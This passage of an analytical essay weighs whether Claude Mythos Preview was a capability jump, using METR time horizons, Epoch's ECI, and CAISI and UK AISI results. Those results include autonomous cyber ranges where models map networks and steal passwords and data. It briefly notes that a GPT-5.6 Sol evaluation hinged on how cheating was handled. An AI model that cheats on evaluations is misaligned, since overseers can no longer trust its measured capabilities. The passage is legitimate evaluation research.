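METR's chart therefore seems to record ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Equal distances on the chart correspond to roughly equal gains in the log-odds of success, which is what the ability score measures. On a chart of the corrected horizons, the minutes are more accurate, but equal distances no longer represent equal gains.

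### Can any scale of ability have equal steps?

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues more fundamentally that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. A one-degree rise in temperature is the same amount of warming whether it starts at 10 degrees or 30. Test scores can rank models, but they can't show that one improvement is twice as large as another. The ECI has regular intervals only because Epoch AI assumes that scores follow a logistic curve. A different curve could fit the data about as well and space the models differently.

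Lewis found that a model's time horizon doubles with about every six percentage points added to its total score on METR's tasks. We could therefore describe the same progress as a steady rise in score or as exponential growth in hours. He suggests that the growth in hours may be exponential because people take many times longer on tasks that are moderately harder for them.

Treating hours as a direct measure of capability also implies that Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by more than all the earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, and the difference of 426 minutes is larger than the 293 reached before it. Few people would accept this conclusion, which is a good reason to compare horizons by ratios instead of differences.

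He also questions whether the ECI and time horizons independently confirm that progress sped up in 2024. METR's suite combines single-step and multi-step tasks. Small gains on each step multiply, as in the example of a ten-step attack, so scores on multi-step tasks should rise more steeply even if the underlying progress is steady. The best models moved from single-step to multi-step tasks at around the time the trend steepened.

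The ECI may have a similar problem, because many new mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards. Lewis found that these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Both measures could show an acceleration because they switched to sharper tests at the same time.

This is plausible, but Lewis himself considers the evidence far from conclusive. The benchmark slopes in the ECI should correct for differences in sharpness, but only if the assumed curve is right. Reasoning models also arrived in 2024, so a real acceleration would have appeared at the same time as the suspected artefact.

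The objection matters for measuring jumps because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another, which changes how far a new model is above the trend. It matters less for the gap between two laboratories when that gap is measured in time, because the comparison needs only the order of the scores and the dates. If one laboratory reaches a certain score in April and another reaches it in July, the second is three months behind however we stretch the scale.

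### Time horizons outside software

METR's July 2025 study estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly and doubled about every 20 months.

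These estimates are rougher than those for METR's own tasks. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts. Some had only an overall published score, which is not enough to calculate both a horizon and a slope, so for those METR assumed the average slope from its software tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes predicting human times from models' results, criticises this approach for relying on benchmark-specific rules of thumb and on strong assumptions about how tasks are structured.

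A horizon is informative only if longer tasks are noticeably harder for AI. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models. At that limit, the formula gives an 80% horizon 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Questions about videos failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which would be meaningless. METR suspected that a question about a long video requires no more steps than one about a short video. For GPT-4o mini, even the length of the relevant parts of a video had little or no relationship with success.

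Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a similarly weak relationship across ordinary office and professional work. They collected 41 models' answers to about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. People with experience in each job rated the answers from 1 to 9, with 7 or higher meaning an employer could use the answer without edits.

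The models succeeded on 60% of the tasks. Starting from that rate, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success to about 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's original data, the same increase would lower it to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues could not detect any decline with length in half of the 22 occupation groups.

The choice of occupations can't fully explain the difference, because the decline was also slow for computing and mathematical jobs. Errors in the workers' time estimates are also an unlikely explanation, since the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5. The kind of task is a more likely explanation. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. METR's longer tasks require a model to take many actions, and an early mistake can ruin the result.

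A flat curve also makes doubling times misleading. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the length of tasks that models could handle doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. But with a curve this flat, a model's horizon doubles when its success rate on a task rises from 50% to 52%. With the slope from METR's data, the rate would have to rise to 58%. Mertens and colleagues therefore preferred to measure progress by success rates, which rose by eight to ten percentage points a year.

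## What METR's time horizons can say about a jump

METR tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR doesn't report precise estimates above 16 hours because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. It considers measurements in this range too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

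Time horizons may still help decide whether Mythos Preview was a jump. METR said it could still use its tasks to identify a model much more capable than the best public ones, and its results contain more information than the headline figure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in the data file behind METR's chart.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes (95% interval) |
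|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 (24–109) |
| Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 186 (96–402) |

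The fitted curve crosses 50% at 17.4 hours, which makes that a convenient figure for calculations. METR doesn't claim that it is a precise estimate.

### Why the estimate is weak at the top of the scale

METR needs results from tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon to estimate where its success rate falls to 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours, so METR had many longer tasks to test it on. But METR's longest task takes 30 hours, which is less than twice the estimated horizon for Mythos Preview.

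By a rough calculation, the longest tasks provide little information about a model's horizon. Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.8 in METR's formula. With that slope, a model should pass 38% of 16-hour tasks if its horizon is 8.5 hours, 52% if it is 17.4 hours and 73% if it is 55 hours. On five such tasks, that means an average of 1.9, 2.6 or 3.6 passes. The two ends of the interval, 8.5 and 55 hours, therefore differ by an average of less than two passed tasks.

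Results on shorter tasks help METR estimate long horizons, because a model with a longer horizon should also fail less often on four-hour tasks. But METR can only use those results to estimate a 17-hour horizon by assuming that the curve relating success rate to task length keeps the same shape. If a model passes every task, the method gives no finite estimate, because a longer horizon always fits the results slightly better.

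METR could still detect a very large jump. With the same slope, a model with a 200-hour horizon should pass about 88% of 16-hour tasks, so it would fail very few of METR's longest tasks. The results are good evidence that the early checkpoint had not made a jump that large, but they are much less informative about a lead of a few months.

### Testing the result against the trend

We can estimate what METR should have found if progress had continued at its usual pace:

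expected horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

The table projects the horizon to 7 April 2026 using METR's January doubling times of 89 and 131 days, and a third doubling time of four months. According to Metavert, METR's current fit revises the 131 days to 129, with an interval from 104 to 158.

| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 131 days |
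|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: 11 h 59 min, 61 days earlier | 19 hours | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Opus 4.5: 4.9 hours, about 134 days earlier | 14 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Mythos Preview's time horizon of 17.4 hours is almost exactly on trend when measured from Opus 4.6. It is about two weeks behind if we assume the fastest doubling time and ten days ahead if we assume the slowest. It is one to three and a half months ahead when measured from Opus 4.5.

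The baselines give different results because Opus 4.6 was far above the projection from Opus 4.5. Anthropic's best horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12 hours in about 73 days, while even the fastest doubling time predicts less than nine hours. If both values are right, the jump on METR's scale came in February with Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview kept the lead without adding much to it. If the value for Opus 4.6 is too high, part of its apparent jump belongs to Mythos Preview.

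Projecting from an earlier model still leaves it unclear whether there was a jump. GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes, from August 2025, projects to 13 to 24 hours eight months later, or somewhat less after METR's March correction. Over that period, the choice of doubling time affects the projection more than any error in the starting value.

The version and date of Mythos Preview also affect the comparison. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, thinks the early checkpoint was notably less capable than the April release. The table therefore compares a March model with the level expected in April. If we date the checkpoint to mid-March, its position improves by about three weeks, to between ten days and a month ahead of the projection from Opus 4.6. METR has not published a horizon for the April version, though that horizon would presumably be longer.

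The capability gap between laboratories looks larger than the jump. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest 50% horizon of the other laboratories' models in METR's data, at 6.4 hours. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview had a horizon 2.7 times as long, which is a lead of nearly six months if horizons double every four months. But Opus 4.6 already had almost twice Gemini's horizon, which means much of this gap existed before Mythos Preview. METR's data don't include GPT-5.5, the most important model for the comparison.

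### What the interval excludes

Suppose that extending the trend from Opus 4.6 gives an expected horizon of 17 hours, and that horizons double every four months. The bottom of METR's interval is then four months behind the trend, and the top is almost seven months ahead. The result is compatible with no jump, with the jump of one or two months estimated on the public ECI, and with the five months estimated on Anthropic's index. It counts against a jump of eight months or more, which would require a horizon of at least about 68 hours.

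The estimates from *How good is Mythos?* and Anthropic thus both fit within the same interval. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* shows what the larger estimate would mean in hours. It fits a straight line relating Claude models' scores on Anthropic's index to the logarithm of their time horizons, then uses that line to predict a new model's horizon from its score. The line fit earlier models very closely, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon.

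The line predicts a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7. The Mythos Preview value is five months ahead of the projection from Opus 4.6 at a four-month doubling time, a lead that agrees with the one on Anthropic's index. It is more than twice METR's central value but well inside METR's interval. Before METR published its result, the essay warned that the tasks were too short to confirm a value this high. METR also tested the weaker checkpoint, so its result is not a fair test of the prediction.

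Opus 4.6's interval is even wider and contains all of Mythos Preview's, so the two intervals taken separately can't show that Mythos Preview was better. The comparison is somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but in a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) describes the error bars for such comparisons as only "a bit smaller" and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

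### How much depends on the method

The verdict depends heavily on Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon is one of the least certain. In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry recalculated it under different assumptions. He focused on Opus 4.6 because it then had the longest horizon, which made its estimate especially sensitive to the method.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
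|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Count every attempt under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | just over 2 h |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Adjust for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The same-slope values and the 80% value for private tasks follow from Barry's noise-adjusted results and the percentage changes he reports. All the 50% values are below METR's published estimate and inside its interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The mistake METR had corrected earlier that month was in the same direction.

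Several of these changes make the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon. Suppose a model passes 70% of three-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon is 12.3 hours and its 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. With a slope of 0.9 and the same success rate on three-hour tasks, the horizons are 7.7 and 1.7 hours.

Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow. METR chooses the curve that makes the model's actual results most probable, so unexpected failures have a large effect on the fit. A failure on a task with a 99.9% predicted chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. A flatter curve reduces this effect by lowering the predicted success rate on easy tasks, but it also raises the predicted rate on very long ones. Because no tasks are longer than 30 hours, there are few results on very long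 tasks to counteract the flattening.

Barry tried several remedies, including curves that allow for more careless mistakes and methods that don't assume a particular formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of method changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The horizons of most other models changed less.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so they might have been in a model's training data. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench problems. On the four that Opus 4.5 didn't always solve, its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

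Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere, so the improvement is probably real. But a handful of problems of one type added almost five hours to the model's time horizon. Mythos Preview then had very little room to improve on those problems, which may make its gain over Opus 4.6 look smaller than it was.

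If we start from 7 h 11 min instead, the trend reaches 10 to 12 hours by 7 April, and Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours looks two to three and a half months ahead of it. The comparison is unfair because Mythos Preview's value includes the public tasks. To show whether the lead is real, METR would have to publish Mythos Preview's horizon on private tasks.

Noise in the task lengths is harder to correct. For most of the longest tasks, the human times are only estimates. The highest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, so a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit. Some tasks that METR lists as short actually take longer, and failures on them lower the 80% horizon.

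To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths. He generated 200 altered datasets at each noise level, fitted a trend to the resulting horizons and extended it back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. The estimate is very rough, because adding as much noise as the data already contained produced anything from no change to a 150% increase. Barry couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

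He also tried a simpler approach, capping task lengths at eight hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Grossly overestimated task lengths are therefore unlikely to explain the long horizons by themselves.

Noise made little difference to the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5, so it could make progress appear to have accelerated recently by inflating only the newest values. If noise inflated Mythos Preview's horizon as much as Opus 4.6's, Mythos Preview's corrected horizon would be about 11 hours, within the range projected from Opus 4.5. The apparent jump from Opus 4.5 could then disappear, although correcting Opus 4.5's own horizon would restore some of it.

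Barry thought the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than any of these decisions about the analysis. With so few long tasks, a suite with a different mix of skills could favour a different model.

### The 80% horizon

METR has more tasks around the length of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which is 3 hours 6 minutes. The previous best was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.5 hours, so the record roughly doubled in less than three months. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* also used 80% horizons for its comparison, because they were still within the range of METR's tasks.

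METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the same doubling times should apply. Projecting from Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gives an expected 80% horizon of between 1.6 and 2.3 hours on 7 April. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was longer than all of these projections, which puts it about one to four months ahead of them. Unlike the 50% result, the 80% result points to a jump whichever of the three models we start from.

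The interval for the 80% horizon is also narrower: its upper end is about four times its lower end, compared with six and a half times for the 50% horizon. But its lower end is 1.6 hours, the same as the lowest projection, so the 80% result alone doesn't rule out an ordinary advance.

The prediction from Anthropic's index was 5.5 hours, above the measured 3.1 but inside the interval. The difference may reflect the weaker checkpoint, the uncertainty in METR's estimate, or a gain that was large on Anthropic's tests but smaller on METR's. A result for the April version could help separate these explanations.

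There is a more serious problem with treating the two horizons as separate evidence. METR reads both from one curve, and they disagree about the jump only because the curves for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have different slopes. These are the success rates that the published horizons imply:

| Task length | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview (early) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
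| 8 hours | 56% | 65% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 39% |

According to these curves, Mythos Preview failed much less often than Opus 4.6 on short tasks and was clearly better on tasks of several hours, but hardly better on the longest. This could be a real gain in reliability, or it could reflect a few careless mistakes by Opus 4.6. If we ignore Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubles, and Mythos Preview's is only about one and a half times as long.

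Fitting the same slope to every model avoids this problem, and this fit also predicted unseen results best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, and the shared slope works out to about 0.84. Mythos Preview's own slope is close to 0.84, so its 50% horizon should stay near 16 or 17 hours. Its horizon would then be about twice that of Opus 4.6 at every success rate.

On that basis, Mythos Preview was roughly one to two and a half months ahead of the projection from Opus 4.6. This calculation is rough because METR has not published a same-slope result for Mythos Preview, and the usual uncertainty about the tasks remains. But it resolves the conflict between the two horizons and suggests a modest jump, similar in size to the estimates on the public ECI. However, those estimates are for the April version, which is stronger than the one METR tested.

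### The objection about reliability

Marcus objected that a horizon at 50% success does not measure reliable performance. He accepted that Mythos Preview could do nearly all of METR's tasks at that standard, but he called the standard arbitrary and argued that there was plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. He therefore considered the claim that the model had "broken" METR's chart a distraction.

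He is right that the shortage of long tasks is mainly a problem for the 50% horizon and that the choice of standard matters in practice.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens Mythos Preview's time horizon but increases its relative lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's horizon was 1.5 times as long as Opus 4.6's at 50% success and 2.7 times as long at 80%. If we extend the fitted curves to 95%, the horizons are about 27 minutes for Mythos Preview and five minutes for Opus 4.6, more than a fivefold difference.

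The fivefold figure is too uncertain to use as evidence of a jump, because it depends on the slopes and on results from very short tasks. For similar reasons, METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not succeed on 99% of them. So we have little direct evidence about the level of reliability that Marcus considers important.

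His other objection is that METR's tasks cover only software and leave out the work of overseeing projects for months or years. This limits what we can conclude about jobs or general intelligence. It matters less when comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, because both were tested on the same kinds of tasks, but a jump on those tasks could still be a narrow gain.

### What a longer scale would require

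In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described its tasks as "nearly saturated" and said it needed longer ones. Adding tasks has helped before. When METR (2026) expanded its task set to create the current suite, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Longer tasks take a lot of work to calibrate. To time three people on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours, METR would need 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one full-time employee. Failed attempts would add to that total because they don't count as timings. Expert estimates would take less time, but they would add to the noise that already makes the longest horizons hard to interpret.

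METR also can't create a long task by joining short ones. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals the next fault.

New tasks may not stay useful for long. If horizons double every four months, the trend would rise from 17.4 hours to a 40-hour working week in about five months and to a 160-hour working month in just over a year. To measure a model with a month-long horizon well, METR would need tasks that take people several months.

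One possible way to extend the scale to longer tasks is to add tasks like those in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents reimplement existing programs. In April 2026, METR reported early results in which agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including one with a codebase of 16,000 lines. An existing program gives an agent a clear target, which may make these tasks much easier for AI than other tasks that take people as long, so the results don't show that the agents had time horizons of several weeks on METR's usual tasks. Adding many tasks like this could also change what the scale measures.

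In July METR also proposed a measure other than human working time, the "expenditure horizon", for an agent's ability to optimise something. It tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model faster. A measure like this could still separate models that pass every task in a fixed set, because there would be room to produce a better result. But it would measure a narrower skill, and we could not add its values to the existing chart.

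No later METR time horizon resolves the question. Metavert read METR's data file on 6 October 2026 and found that the last logged update was from 8 May, when Mythos Preview was added. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR's *Featured Research* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September, but neither that page nor METR's *Notes*, which runs to 16 November, lists a replacement for the January task suite. METR's November finding that Anthropic had sped up used Anthropic's own index, so it doesn't provide the independent check that a longer set of tasks could.

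## What government tests found

METR is independent of the AI companies, but it ran out of hard tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have compared Mythos Preview with its rivals on other tests. Neither government body sells a model, so neither has a commercial reason to choose tests that suit one company. They also run the models themselves under common conditions, whereas different companies' system cards report results from different set-ups.

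Companies also let these testers use models with some safeguards switched off. This matters for hacking tests, because otherwise a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. But the testers still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, and Mythos Preview's results improved when AISI received a later checkpoint.

### One set of tests for several laboratories

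CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers a Chinese model but also contains results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The table adds Opus 4.6's scores from an evaluation CAISI published in May. All figures are percentages, with standard errors for the two newer models.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | – | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
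| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 46 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 79 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 72 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all five benchmarks in the table that have scores for both models, and by about 20 points on two of them. One of the two is PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, so its answers are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. This is good independent evidence that Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor in several fields.

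The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is much smaller. CAISI also used three sets of competition mathematics problems, on which both models scored 95% or more. Across all nine benchmarks, Mythos Preview led on five and GPT-5.5 on four. Most of these leads could be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.5's lead of 4.9 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

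Only two differences are clearly larger than that, and both favour Mythos Preview. One is on SWE-bench Verified, which has the faulty problems described earlier. The other is on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview leads by 16.5 points. The standard errors there may be too small, since CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 ± 0.9 and then, in a joint report with AISI two weeks later, at 24%. But an extra error of two or three points would not account for the lead.

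CAISI's results are therefore consistent with Mythos Preview being broadly better than Anthropic's previous model but clearly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only at writing exploits. They don't show whether either model was above trend. The two could have scored similarly on most tests because both were above trend or because neither was.

### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI has a measure that can address this question, at least for hacking. It applies time horizons to self-contained cybersecurity tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

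AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's 80% horizon, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The Mythos Preview results came from the later checkpoint.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. A horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model AISI left out, and AISI got a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks.

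Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI fits its trend to the most capable models from any company at each date, so Anthropic can't have risen above it merely by catching up with OpenAI. Catching up may explain the results for general ability, but it does not explain the results on these cyber tasks well.

Two companies exceeded the trend in the same month, which also makes a discovery unique to Anthropic a less likely explanation. Both companies may have made similar advances, or the suite may happen to favour something both models do well.

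The size of the jump is much less certain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. This leaves the upper end of their horizons uncertain, as METR found with its own longest tasks.

Six tasks are also too few to show how reliable a model is, even if it passes them all. A model that can do 80% of tasks of this kind has about a 26% chance of passing six chosen at random (0.8⁶), and one that can do 61% has about a 5% chance. As with METR's suite, repeated attempts at the same tasks add little information. AISI also had few human timings for these tasks, so the task lengths may be wrong.

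AISI concluded it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the earlier pace or part of a new, faster trend. Only these two models were above the trend line, and they were released 16 days apart, so no analysis could have distinguished between the two possibilities.

The token limit makes the trend harder to interpret. AISI kept the limit because without it the models succeed so often that a horizon is impossible to calculate. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the best models' horizon was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is longer than the longest task in the suite as AISI described it in May. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. At that steeper rate, a horizon that had been doubling every five months would double about every three. AISI's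 doubling times therefore describe progress under a particular token limit.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which require many connected actions instead of one self-contained solution. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and must steal data from a protected database. This requires mapping the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering unfamiliar software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

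According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. The network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off security alerts, so success does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that the first checkpoint had finished the attack in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before. The later checkpoint finished it in six of ten, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed that attack.

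Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, which is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If the models were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%.

Because GPT-5.5 succeeded three times, Mythos Preview would have needed to succeed in nine out of ten attempts to meet that standard. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, since one attempt can use 100 million tokens.

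The test also can't show that the models were equal. Mythos Preview might really succeed twice as often, and its result on "Cooling Tower" also suggests this. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview also scored six and three on "The Last Ones", so the same caution applies to them. For that comparison, Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines the ranges with other tests, is better evidence.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

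Counting only finished attacks can also make steady progress look sudden, as in the earlier example of a ten-step attack. The effect is stronger in "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps. If a model has the same chance of completing each step and stops at the first failure, its chance of finishing is that per-step chance raised to the 32nd power.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
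|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of finishing the attack rises from 19% to 52%, but the average number of steps it completes rises by only about half. Counting only finished attacks would therefore make the model look almost three times as good.

This point became well known in a 2023 debate about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear abruptly when language models reached a certain size. Critics argued that many of these abilities looked abrupt because the tests gave no credit for partly correct answers. When researchers rescored the same answers with partial credit, improvement often looked gradual.

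AISI's results show a similar contrast. This table includes Kimi K3, a Chinese model that UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested in July. Their report averages the results of the most capable US models, apparently the ones that finished six and seven of ten attempts.

| Model | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
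| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Most capable US models in July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Opus 4.6 finished no attacks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one. The gap looks smaller when measured in steps, because Opus 4.6 already got halfway through the attack and Mythos Preview got six steps further.

Before that gain, Anthropic's best model had gone from roughly step 11 to step 16 in the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The starting figure is based on GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average in the joint tests. AISI had found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. At the earlier pace, Anthropic's best model would have reached about step 20 by the Mythos announcement. The first checkpoint reached step 22, which put it less than a month ahead of that pace.

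The later checkpoint was probably further ahead. If it averaged about 28.5 steps, like the best US models in July, it was around four months ahead on the same calculation. Both estimates are rough because the trend is based on only two earlier models. But they show that the first checkpoint's result looks much less dramatic when partial progress is counted.

The average number of steps completed also has a weakness as a measure, because steps differ in difficulty. If steps were equally hard and independent, a model that averages 22 steps would finish about 46% of its attempts, but the first checkpoint finished 30%. Opus 4.6 would have finished about two in ten, but it finished none. Ten attempts are too few to disprove the assumption of equal, independent steps, but a likely explanation is that a few hard steps stop many attempts. Getting past one of those steps may require more skill than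 the ten easy steps before it.

A full assessment would include the completion rate, the number of steps completed, and the points where attempts stall. The number of steps completed better shows whether ability itself has jumped, but the completion rate is a better guide to danger because an attacker may care only about finishing.

All-or-nothing scoring may also explain why AISI's April report described "continued improvement" on separate hacking challenges but "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. Steady improvement at single tasks could produce both results. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, and no model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025.

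### A harder network

"The Last Ones" did not stay difficult for long. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company's network, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. Its internal traffic is encrypted and its machines have automated protection. A model has to recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research section. AISI planted a route to the goal in "The Last Ones" but did not do so here, so the model has to find its own.

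Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Small samples are enough when the difference is this large. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, three failures against GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would occur by chance only about once in 360 times.

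The results are therefore strong evidence that the Astra models were better at this task, but they don't show how much better. AISI counted an attempt as successful only if the model produced the right password data, so GPT-5.6 Sol would score zero whether it failed at the last obstacle or made almost no progress. Success rates also don't distinguish the two Astra models, because both succeeded on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, though, with a median time of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

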